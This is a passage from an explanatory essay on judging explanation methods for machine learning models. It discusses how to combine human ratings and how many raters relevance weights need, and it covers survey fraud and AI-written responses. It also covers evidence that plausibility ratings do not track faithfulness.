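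Separate weights for each group would solve this but would be less reliable. If the single-rater reliability is 0.2 in each group, splitting 42 people into two groups of 21 reduces the reliability of the mean from 0.91 to 0.84. Splitting them into 11 nationalities leaves about four people per group and a reliability of about 0.5. A compromise is to move each group's average part of the way towards the overall average, moving smaller groups further. Researchers should also choose the groups before looking at the ratings, because with enough ways of dividing 42 people, some division will show a large difference by chance.

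Kazmierczak and colleagues found that annotators' agreement with the mode was generally consistent across age and sex, though slightly lower among older annotators. This is only partly reassuring. Seventeen of the 24 annotators were women, so women usually supplied most of the five ratings and largely determined the mode. The oldest annotator was 37, and all of them came from one country. A more direct test would compare the average scores that different groups gave to the same explanations.

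Some of the disagreement within a group may also come from people having different explanations of their own for the prediction. Fifteen of the PASTA annotators wrote down what made them recognize the object in a picture. Kazmierczak and colleagues found a slight correlation between the ratings and how much the wording of these reasons overlapped with that of the concept-based explanations.

### Ways of combining the ratings

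The *mean* is calculated from every rating and can serve directly as a weight. Using it requires assuming that the difference between 1 and 2 is as large as the difference between 4 and 5, and a few extreme ratings can shift it.

The *mode*, or most common rating, doesn't reflect the views of anyone outside the largest group. For ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the mode is 1, although three of the five people gave a 3 or more. The mean is 2.8. Kazmierczak and colleagues used the mode to train the PASTA-score, a program that predicts ratings, because annotators often failed to reach a consensus. But the mode is least stable when raters disagree. If one of the two people who gave a 1 had given a 4, the mode would have jumped from 1 to 4, while the mean would have risen only from 2.8 to 3.4. In about a third of the ways five people could rate an explanation, no single score is the most common.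 The mode makes more sense for categories that have no order, such as the reason someone disliked an explanation.

*Rater models* give some people's answers more influence than others'. The best known is the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that every item has one true answer and estimates how often each rater gives each possible answer when a particular answer is true. It starts with initial estimates of the true answers, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate each rater's accuracy. It then uses those accuracies to improve the estimated answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

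For example, suppose two raters call an explanation correct and a third calls it incorrect. A majority vote would label it correct. But if the model estimates that the first two are right 60% of the time and the third is right 95% of the time, these votes are much more likely if the explanation is incorrect (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152) than if it is correct (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018). If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the explanation is incorrect is 89%.

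This method is good for finding out whether an explanation follows from a rule, because that question has a true answer. It is poorly suited to finding out whether an explanation is intuitive, because the model treats a minority with different tastes as inaccurate raters and reduces their influence. This removes the differences that separate weights would preserve. The method also needs a lot of data. On a five-point scale, the standard version estimates 20 numbers for each rater. The PASTA annotators gave more than enough ratings for this, about 4,400 each per question, but a respondent in the royal family survey gave at most about 41.

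For the royal family weights, the mean is a sensible default, as long as the researchers publish the spread and check for groups.

### Treating disagreement as information

Bogaert and colleagues study the disagreement itself. They use the term "human label variation", which Barbara Plank popularized for the idea that differences between annotators can reflect real ambiguity or differences in interpretation.

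The researchers also had 42 participants, of whom 26 were journalism students and 16 came from other occupations, such as law and IT. The participants read excerpts from Belgian media and decided whether each came from a news article or an opinion piece. They highlighted the words behind their decision, using three colors to show how important the words were. The students classified 60 excerpts but all agreed on only 16. The researchers picked ten of those 16 for the other participants and for their main analysis.

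This choice makes the study especially relevant to explanations, because its readers mostly agreed on the answer but could still differ over the reasons. They agreed more on what to highlight in opinion pieces than in news. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that opinion pieces contain obvious signs of a personal view, while news has a neutral style with fewer clear signals. If they are right, low agreement is partly due to the text and not just the readers. This result is tentative because the study used only five excerpts of each kind.

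The researchers also trained 100 copies of a French language model that differed only in their random seeds. On eight of the ten excerpts, all 100 copies gave the same classification, but the words that influenced it varied from copy to copy, much as people can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Unlike the people, the copies were generally more consistent on news than on opinion when the comparison included every word.

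A benchmark could keep this kind of information instead of losing it by averaging. With the individual ratings, researchers could calculate ExplaiNE's and GNNExplainer's scores 42 times, using one respondent's ratings as the weights each time, and report for how many respondents each method scored higher. ExplaiNE leads even without the ratings, so it would probably win for most respondents. If two methods scored closer together, a split of 22 to 20 would be a useful warning that the better method depends on the reader.

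## How many raters a weight needs

The royal family survey had 42 respondents, and a different 42 people would have produced somewhat different weights. The size of the difference depends on how much individual ratings vary and how many people give them.

### The margin of error of one weight

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the individual ratings of one rule, and *n* the number of raters. If the raters answer independently, the sum of their ratings has a variance of *n* × *s*². The average is that sum divided by *n*, so its variance is *s*² ÷ *n*. The square root of this is the standard error:

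standard error of a weight = *s* ÷ √*n*

About 95% of samples give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the one we would get by asking everybody.

Halliwell and colleagues published no standard deviations, so we have to assume one, and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 seems reasonable. It equals 1.2 points on a five-point scale, where answers picked at random would have a standard deviation of 0.35 on the 0 to 1 scale. With that value and 42 raters, the standard error is 0.3 ÷ √42 = 0.046, and the 95% interval is about ±0.09. An interval of ±0.05 would take (1.96 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05)², or about 139 raters.

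With 42 raters, the interval is almost 0.2 wide and the weights are rounded to tenths, so a rule with a published weight of 0.6 could easily have a true weight of 0.5 or 0.7. If the true averages are spread evenly along the scale, roughly a third of the weights are rounded to the wrong tenth, and about half would change if another 42 people took the survey.

Rounding a weight to one decimal adds an error of up to 0.05 in either direction to a figure whose second decimal is already uncertain. On average, this reduces precision as much as losing 12 of the 42 respondents. Publishing two decimals with the standard error would avoid this loss and still show how uncertain the weight is.

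The normalizing formula can also enlarge the error. If the researchers rescaled the averages so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, they stretched the sampling error too. With averages between 2.2 and 4.6 on a five-point scale, an error of ±0.09 becomes about ±0.15.

### Telling two explanations apart

A benchmark mostly needs to know which of two explanations people find clearer. If the same people rate both, the difference between the averages has a standard error of:

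√(2 × *s*² × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's ratings of the two explanations. It is usually positive because a strict rater gives both low ratings. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels this strictness.

The number of raters also depends on statistical power, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the probability that a test will detect a true effect. Researchers often aim for 80%. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. So for a true difference *d*:

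*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × *s*² × (1 − *r*) ÷ *d*²

With *s* = 0.3, *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, this gives about 99 raters. If different people rated each explanation, each would need about 142 raters.

| Raters | 95% interval for one weight | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.19 | 0.31 |
| 20 | ±0.13 | 0.22 |
| 42 | ±0.09 | 0.15 |
| 99 | ±0.06 | 0.10 |
| 139 | ±0.05 | 0.08 |
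| 400 | ±0.03 | 0.05 |

With 42 raters, the power to detect a difference of 0.1 is only about 45%. Low power also distorts the differences that reach significance, as Card and colleagues emphasize. At this sample size, an observed difference must be at least 0.107 to be significant, so if the true difference is 0.1, every significant result exaggerates it. The significant results would average about 0.15.

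Comparing many explanations requires more raters. Nine explanations of a parent form 36 pairs. Even if people found all nine equally intuitive, we would expect one or two of the 36 tests to be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.14% here. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.20, and the number of raters rises from 99 to about 206. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 36, the next with 5% ÷ 35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

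Researchers who care about only one comparison, such as chains of parents against explanations that go through a brother, can avoid this burden by naming that comparison before they collect the ratings.

### When rounding picks the winner

An uncertain weight does little harm if the ranking of the explanation methods stays the same, but in the earlier example the ranking changes. Under the search-engine formulas, method B's half-wrong answer beat method A's complete one by 0.49 to 0.43 when A's explanation had a weight of 0.4. With a weight of 0.5, A would win by 0.51 to 0.46.

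The winner changes from B to A at a weight of 0.45, which is also where rounding to a tenth switches from down to up. An average rating of 0.449 is published as a weight of 0.4, and B wins by about 0.05, while an average of 0.451 is published as 0.5, and A wins by about the same margin. Without rounding, both methods would score 0.47 in either case. If one of 42 respondents gave a rating one point higher on a five-point scale, the average would rise by 0.006, enough to change the winner.

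The other version of the formula, which compares the answer with one explanation at a time, is less fragile here. Method B scores 0.60 under it, so Method A would score higher only if its explanation had a weight above 0.6.

Averaging a benchmark's scores over many predictions cancels out errors like this only in part, because all the explanations from one rule share a weight. If the survey's raters happened to score a common rule too low, the error affects every prediction explained by that rule, and testing the methods on more predictions will not help.

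### Resampling the raters and the predictions

A computer can estimate how much a ranking depends on the particular raters and predictions by a method called bootstrapping, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. For the family trees, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 42 respondents at random from the original 42, putting each one back after the draw. Some people will appear twice or more, and about 15 will be missing. Keep all of each person's ratings together.
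2. Recalculate the weights from these respondents, using the same normalizing formula.
3. Draw a new set of test predictions in the same way, as large as the original set.
4. Score both explanation methods on these predictions with the new weights, and record the difference.
5. Repeat the first four steps a few thousand times.
6. Report how often each method came out ahead, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

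Each round must use the same raters and predictions for both methods, so that an easy set of predictions helps them equally. The third step may also need to draw larger units than single predictions. Marie Anne's and her brother's links to their grandmother depend on many of the same facts, so drawing whole branches of the family would be safer.

For the single prediction in the example, suppose that the two average ratings were 0.9 and 0.4, with the standard deviation and correlation assumed above. If we resampled the raters and used unrounded weights, method A would come out ahead in about 13% of rounds under the search-engine formulas, while method B would win almost every round under the other version. The scores of 0.49 and 0.43 alone would not show that the result under the search-engine formulas is much less stable.

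The 13% measures how stable the ranking is when we draw again from the same kind of people, and isn't quite the probability that A is really better. It doesn't account for people the survey didn't reach. The procedure also requires the individual ratings, because we can't resample respondents from a table of averages.

### Why many ratings can carry little information

It is tempting to count the survey's ratings, perhaps 1,722 of them, instead of its 42 respondents. But someone who is strict about one rule is probably strict about the others too. When each person gives *m* ratings and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent ratings is:

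total number of ratings ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.3, the 1,722 ratings are equivalent to about 132 independent ones for estimating how highly people rate these explanations in general. Adding more rules would hardly help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 42 ÷ 0.3 = 140.

Even a weak correlation between one person's responses matters when each person answers many questions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 responses from 32 students who tried to predict what a model would do. If responses from the same student had a correlation of 0.05, all 2,166 would be about as informative as 500 independent responses.

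The same formula applies to the items being rated, with *m* as the number of ratings per item. For instance, KGExplainer's 78 judgements covered only 20 links, and if a link has one obviously good explanation, that explanation will get several votes.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores this. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. From these ratings they simulated a comparison between a model that answered like the raters and a slightly worse one, with 30% of its answers changed at random. In one analysis they drew raters separately for each conversation, as if every rating came from a different person. In the other they drew people at random and kept each person's ratings together.

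With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the ratings were treated as independent and 0.045 when they were not. Assuming independence made the evidence look stronger than it was. The effect was larger for a set of social media comments rated in batches of 20, where the same raters judged the whole batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

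### Choosing the number in advance

The formulas above cover one weight or one pair of explanations. For more complicated designs, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Researchers write down what they expect, including the true difference and how much raters and items vary, then use a computer to generate thousands of datasets from those assumptions and run the planned test on each. The power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power afterwards from the difference the study found, since a difference that was large by chance would make the study look well powered.

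Card and colleagues also examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language technology, all of which used ratings on a scale. In 57% of the experiments, three people rated each item, and 34% didn't report the number. To find out what differences such studies could detect, they estimated the variation among raters and items from several large datasets. With typical variation, three workers rating 100 items could reliably detect a difference between two systems only if it was about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

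Three raters are even less adequate for setting weights than for comparing systems, because a comparison averages over 100 items, while each weight is estimated separately. With three raters, the 95% interval for each weight would be about ±0.34.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters by simulating comparisons based on five sets of human judgements. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the adequate design with the fewest ratings almost always had more than 10 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, add that the best split depends on the measure. Extra raters help more than extra items if the measure captures the full range of opinion, but less if it uses only the majority vote.

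A relevance weight is closer to the second case, because it averages everyone's ratings. The benchmark also fixes the number of items to rate at 41 rules, so the whole budget can go to raters.

These figures are not a general rule. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues report minimum budgets of 200 to 20,000 ratings, depending on the dataset and the measure.

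A small pilot study is therefore more useful than a number taken from elsewhere. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, aimed for average ratings with a reliability of at least 0.75. In the pilot, people rated 30 drawings, and the researchers estimated how strongly two raters' scores correlate. Because 30 drawings give only a rough estimate, they based the plan on the lower end of its likely range. They collected 12 ratings per drawing for creativity, rather than the about seven suggested by the best estimate, so the study should still reach its target if the pilot overestimated the correlation.

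For family rules, the pilot should estimate the standard deviation of the ratings and the correlation between rules. The target should be a margin of error rather than a level of reliability, because reliability also depends on how much the rules differ from one another.

### Who answers the survey

All these calculations assume that the respondents are a random sample of the people the explanations are meant for. Surveys like this often recruit whoever is easy to reach, such as colleagues and students. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for reporting such studies, has fields for the number of evaluators, whether they were experts, whether they were paid, and a power calculation. Halliwell and colleagues do not report how they recruited their respondents or whether they paid them.

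Adding raters will not correct a biased sample. If the people who are easy to reach rate a rule 0.1 higher than the intended readers would, the typical total error is about 0.11 with 42 raters and still 0.10 with 1,000.

Careless respondents increase the number of raters needed. Justin Sulik, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, expects 5% to 10% of online survey data to be junk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. If 10% of respondents answer at random, a weight of 0.9 falls to 0.86 and every difference between weights shrinks by a tenth. Detecting an original difference of 0.1 would then take about 122 raters instead of 99.

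Bad answers can be biased rather than random. In studies of problematic accounts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, Leib Litman's team found that the respondents said yes more often than no. Such answers would raise all the weights. The accounts looked automated, but 96% of the problematic respondents used Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, and video interviews confirmed that people were running the accounts. Litman has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, but that interest doesn't easily explain the interview evidence.

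Attention checks catch some careless respondents, but Sulik points out that anyone can have a momentary lapse. Discarding a person's 41 ratings because of one mistake would be unwise. Researchers could add two or three absurd rules to the family survey, such as "Y is X's grandparent if Y is X's child", and remove only people who rate all of them as intuitive.

Payment and open access attract deliberate fraud. *Attack of the bots* (Madola, DeWitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a North Carolina health survey that offered a financial incentive and was meant for people who scanned a code at certain locations. It received 13 responses in six months, then more than 500 in one hour after someone posted it on social media. Fraudsters have much less reason to target an unpaid survey about French royalty.

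### Answers written by language models

Passing a standard attention check is no longer good evidence that a person answered a survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of these checks.

That doesn't tell us how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who use a language model for help and programs that complete a survey alone. They argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it.

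Two later studies tried to measure the problem. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested participants on seven platforms. Their preprint reports that between 6% and 41% failed the AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests caught every AI respondent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the humans online, the true shares of AI respondents would range from about 4% to 40%.

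*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, gives much lower figures. Among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, it found that 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk were automated, compared with at most 1% on any other platform. Differences in quality between the human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than automated responses did. Part of the gap may come from what the two studies counted, since a person who consults a chatbot could fail an AI test without being an automated program.

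The detectors' accuracy is also uncertain. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's tool caught all 125 surveys that AI systems completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Zero errors in 124 is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. The AI surveys came from only five systems, with 25 each, so they are weak evidence of how well the tool detects other systems. Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can check the tool.

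The risk also depends on the task. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, puts text-heavy tasks at the highest risk and supervised or identity-checked studies at lower risk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Raters who only click a number from 1 to 5 have less temptation to use an LLM. Asking them to write their own explanation first helps to interpret their ratings, but would bring back some of the risk.

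AI-written ratings could do more damage than random ones because they may be too similar to one another. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that simulated respondents tended to avoid the ends of scales and varied too little compared with real Americans. Suppose a fifth of the respondents to the royal family survey were programs that always chose the midpoint. A rule that people rate at 0.9 would get a weight of 0.82. A rule that people rate at 0.5 would get the right weight, but its margin of error would appear to be ±0.08, when it should be ±0.10 based on the real respondents alone.

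For a survey of about a hundred people, the simplest protection against false responses is to recruit people whose identity the researchers can confirm, and to have some of them answer in person. The review also recommends sensitivity analyses, which recalculate the results under different assumptions about how many responses are false. In the example with methods A and B, if five more respondents joined the original 42 and gave every explanation the top rating, A would come out ahead under the search-engine formulas.

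## Whether ratings track what the model relied on

Even a survey of careful, honest people only measures what they think of an explanation. Using their ratings to judge explanation methods depends on an argument like this:

1. A rule derives the predicted fact. For example, Anne of Austria is Marie Anne's grandmother because she is the mother of Marie Anne's father.
2. People find the rule clear.
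3. Therefore, a method that returns this explanation has explained the network's prediction well.

The semantic reasoner establishes the first statement and the survey establishes the second, but neither examines the network. The conclusion also requires that the network relied on these two parent facts. It might instead have used a brother's link to the same grandmother. Or Anne of Austria might appear as a grandmother in so many training triples that the network gives her a high score as anybody's grandmother.

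Dropping the ratings would not fill this gap. Max-Jaccard also compares a method's output with explanations that come from rules, so it too assumes that the network's reasons match the rules.

An explanation can match the true answers better than it matches the network it is meant to explain. *EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) trained an RGCN to predict which molecules cause mutations, then used EvoLearner to learn logical rules from the network's predictions. The rules matched the true answers slightly better than they matched the network (an F1 of 0.819 against 0.802). PGExplainer, which picks out parts of the graph, matched the network better than the true answers (0.813 against 0.698). EvoLearner is therefore well ahead when judged against the true answers, but slightly behind PGExplainer when judged against the network's predictions.

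### A clear explanation that the network did not use

The earlier example with methods A and B shows how the missing premise can affect a score. The prediction had two correct explanations: the single fact *a*, with a weight of 0.9, and the pair *b* and *c*, with a weight of 0.4 each. Suppose the network gives the predicted link a probability of 0.90 with the full graph, 0.89 when we delete *a*, and 0.30 when we delete both *b* and *c*. Suppose also that deleting the irrelevant fact *d* has no effect.

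| Returned triples | Generalized F1 | Fall in probability when we delete them |
|---|---|---|
| {*b*, *c*} (method A) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| {*a*, *d*} (method B) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| {*a*} | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Method A found the facts the network relied on, but it gets the lowest weighted score of the three methods. The version of the formula that compares one explanation at a time widens the gap, and max-Jaccard gives {*b*, *c*} and {*a*} the same perfect score.

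Something similar may have happened with Albert III's marriage to Richeza of Poland. ExplaiNE explained it with Richeza's marriage to King Alfonso of Leon and Castile, and the benchmark counted this explanation as a mistake. The marriage to Alfonso is an absurd reason to believe that she married Albert, but it could still be what the network relied on. Training on one of Richeza's marriages can strengthen the entries of her vector that matter for hasSpouse, which can raise the score of her marriage to somebody else. Checking this would require a test on the network, such as deleting the marriage to Alfonso and retraining.

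### The case against judging faithfulness by opinion

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People want an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its prediction, so they have nothing to check the explanation against. Their judgement can therefore only measure plausibility.

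This argument seems right to me for ordinary users. Someone who built a model to work in a known way is an exception, but that person would be comparing the explanation with the design, which doesn't require a rating.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to using correct answers supplied by people to judge explanations. Such answers reflect what people think the model should do, whereas a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to show what went wrong. Halliwell and colleagues' family rules are answers of this kind, chosen because they make sense of family relationships.

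The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation shows the model's reasoning. If the explanation cites earlier convictions but the model relied on, say, the defendant's address, a convincing explanation is worse than a confusing one, because the judge has less reason to question it.

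They don't accept better decisions as proof of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights never show which words the model used.

Researchers still ask people questions they can't answer from what is on the screen. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated 60 pairs of images and saliency maps. One statement they could agree or disagree with was that the explanation "provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision". A student who had misunderstood the model could sincerely agree. The researchers could have checked the students' understanding by asking them to predict what the model would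 do with a new image.

### The case for plausibility

A faithful explanation is useful only if people can understand it. A complete list of a network's weights leaves nothing out, but a reader can't learn from it why the network linked Marie Anne to Anne of Austria. Plausibility is therefore a reasonable goal, as long as researchers call it plausibility and not faithfulness.

*Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method openly designed around what people find plausible. The researchers began with Gradient Rollback, which lists the training triples with the most influence on a predicted link. One of its reasons for predicting that Angela is Marco's sister was that Charlotte is Colin's sister. Interviewees found unconnected facts like this nonsensical and looked for a path between the two people in the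 prediction. They also preferred two or three facts to ten or more. The researchers then built GradPath, which returns a path, such as Angela being Pierre's daughter and Marco being his son.

Di Mauro and colleagues compared GradPath and Gradient Rollback by showing people predicted facts with explanations and asking whether the predictions were correct. On a small family dataset, 23 coworkers were right 83% of the time with GradPath and 35% with Gradient Rollback. On a larger graph drawn from Wikidata and Wikipedia, 105 online participants scored 58.0% and 44.7%. The 35% is worse than guessing, since about half the predictions were correct. This is probably because the researchers counted "not sure" as a wrong answer, so part of the gap between the methods reflects how often people were willing to answer.

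The results are good evidence that paths help people check a prediction, but not that the model used the path. Anyone who knows that Angela and Marco have the same father can work out that she is his sister without a model. The researchers warn that GradPath may be less faithful than Gradient Rollback, because its approximations can accumulate errors along a path.

Which quality matters depends on the user. A genealogist who wants to know whether a predicted link is true needs good reasons to believe it, and can look up the facts in the path. A developer who wants to know why the network keeps predicting false marriages needs to see what the network relied on, even if it looks odd. The royal family weights could help choose an explanation for the genealogist, but the developer can learn very little from a high weighted score.

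### Whether ratings predict understanding

Ratings could still be a rough guide if people gave higher ratings to explanations that helped them understand the model. Hase and Bansal tested this by measuring simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output. In 39 tests, students worked with one of five explanation methods and one of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

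The comparison with ratings comes from a test in which students saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. The edit changed the output half the time. The model was also wrong on half of the original inputs, so students couldn't do well by always giving the true answer. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

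Higher ratings were not clearly associated with better predictions. For the film reviews, the chance of a correct prediction differed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% interval) when the rating was 5 rather than 4. For incomes, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3 points.

These intervals include relationships strong enough to be useful. At the upper end, people would predict the model's output correctly about 30 percentage points more often after an explanation they rated 7 than after one they rated 1. Hase and Bansal say explicitly that they have not ruled out an association.

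The methods with higher average ratings didn't always improve people's predictions more. On the income data, LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around one input, had both the highest rating and the largest improvement, about 11 points across both kinds of test in the study. A combination of four explanations had the second-highest rating but improved predictions by only 0.3 points. People may have rated the combination highly because it contained more information, even though it barely helped them.

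Asking people to predict a model's output from an explanation is a better test of the explanation than asking them to rate it, because their predictions can be checked against the actual output. But the result also depends on the person, who can predict wrongly because a faithful explanation is too hard to follow, or correctly for the wrong reason.

### What helps people and what affects the model

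Two experiments suggest that even if ratings tracked usefulness, they might not track faithfulness. Both measured how much an explanation method helped people and compared that with the result of an automatic test on the model, though neither used ratings.

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) used three explanation methods to rank the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces by their importance to a network that recognizes emotions. They first showed only the top 5% of pixels, then revealed more in steps, up to 60%. At each step, 62 people said whether the face was happy, angry or unclear, and the network classified the same images.

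People did best with the pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation. Its maps tend to trace edges, and people can recognize a smile from an outline, though the network may not be able to. No method was clearly best for the network, and depending on how much was hidden, it sometimes did best with the method that was worst for people.

The experiment used only ten photographs, and every person saw each photograph with all three methods, so they could have remembered a face from an earlier round. The images were also unlike the network's training data, which could have made its results erratic.

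Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study with 1,150 participants. Participants saw images and a model's predictions, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted the model's output for new images without maps. They completed three rounds of five training images and seven test images. Another group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas without using the model. This control is valuable because seeing any map might make people pay more attention.

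In one task, a model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. Without maps, people predicted its output correctly about 62% of the time, averaged over the three rounds. With Grad-CAM, which colours the broad regions that matter to the prediction, they averaged about 82%. With the maps that did not depend on the model, people were slightly less accurate than with no maps. In a second task, with leaves from two plant families, three of the six explanation methods helped significantly. In a third, with two species of fox that the model often confused, none of them did.

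Colin and colleagues then compared these results with a deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people and, if anything, were slightly less useful. The comparison covers six methods, and only two of the tasks showed any benefit, so the evidence for a negative relationship is weak. The deletion test may also have been a poor measure of faithfulness.

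The foxes show another reason a faithful explanation might not help. A map can correctly show that the model relied on the ears without showing whether it responded to their shape, size or colour. When two animals have similar ears, knowing which part of the image the model relied on is not enough to predict its answer.

#### Comparing ratings, understanding and automatic scores

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used all three kinds of measurement in one experiment. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to one of three explanation methods. For each of 12 object classes, participants saw three images with their saliency maps and estimated how often the classifier got that class right. They also judged which of six further images it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and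 trust.

| Method | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | Automatic scores on which it did best (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.98 | 18.1 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.91 | 20.3 | 4 |
| LIME | 3.87 | 21.3 | 1 |

The methods did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. Grad-CAM gave people the most accurate idea of the classifier's performance, with significantly smaller errors, while Guided Backpropagation did best on the automatic scores, including two of the three that measure faithfulness. A developer choosing by satisfaction alone would have had no reason to pick Grad-CAM.

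Understanding improved by a modest two to three points, and satisfaction was also very slightly higher. A larger study might find a small difference in satisfaction, but probably not a big one. The 95% intervals rule out an advantage for Grad-CAM of more than about a third of a point on the five-point scale.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether the automatic scores predicted how people's errors varied across classes. Better deletion scores went with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. Other relationships were the reverse of what one would expect. For LIME, for instance, a better score for adding important pixels back went with larger errors. These results are less certain than they look because each score had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes. An unusually easy class could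 have produced some of the relationships.

### When ratings and faithfulness should coincide

Ratings and faithfulness should agree when the network has learned the rule that people find clear. A two-layer RGCN can pass information from a grandparent to a parent and then to a child, so it could learn to use chains of parents. If it did, the explanation "her father's mother" would be both clear and faithful. We could test this by seeing whether its grandparent predictions get worse for people whose parents are missing from the graph.

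Even then, the ratings would not be the evidence for what the network relied on. If we retrained the network and it learned to use brothers instead, people would still give the parent rule the same rating.

Agreement is also more likely for correct predictions, because there is usually a sensible reason the model could have used. For a wrong prediction, a faithful explanation should often look bad. If the network links Marie Anne to the wrong grandmother, an explanation that makes the link seem reasonable may obscure the mistake.

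#### Models that use shortcuts

Ratings and faithfulness should diverge when a model relies on a shortcut, a clue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. For the husky classifier, a map that highlights the snow is faithful, but snow is a bad reason to call an animal a husky. Someone who rated the map by how they would recognize the animal would give it a low score, even though a developer needs to see that the model relied on the snow.

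Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted shortcuts. They placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added clues to the type of clothing, such as a coloured square in the corner. In the strongest version, the clue matched the type of clothing 95% of the time. Accuracy fell when they made the clues random in a test, which confirmed that the networks had learned to use them.

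They then tried several ways of training the networks to use the clothing instead. Some of these directly moved the saliency maps onto the clothing. They increased the share of the highlighting that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random clues by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the clothing raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the maps less. Better-looking maps were therefore a poor guide to how much the networks had changed.

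Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness by altering the parts of a picture in order of their supposed importance and checking whether the network's output changed most at the start. In one case with a coloured square, a combination of training methods made the network more accurate, less reliant on the square, and more likely to produce maps that highlighted the clothing, but faithfulness fell. The researchers suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had, so they no longer showed how much the square still mattered. The original maps, which highlighted the square, could be very faithful.

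Plausibility in this study means overlap with the outline of the clothing, and nobody rated the maps. The result applies to ratings only if people prefer maps that highlight the object. That seems likely, unless they know about the shortcut and are looking for it.

#### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Language models' explanations of their own answers are often very convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 experiments, one by Palta and colleagues and one by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. This may make people less likely to notice the mistake.

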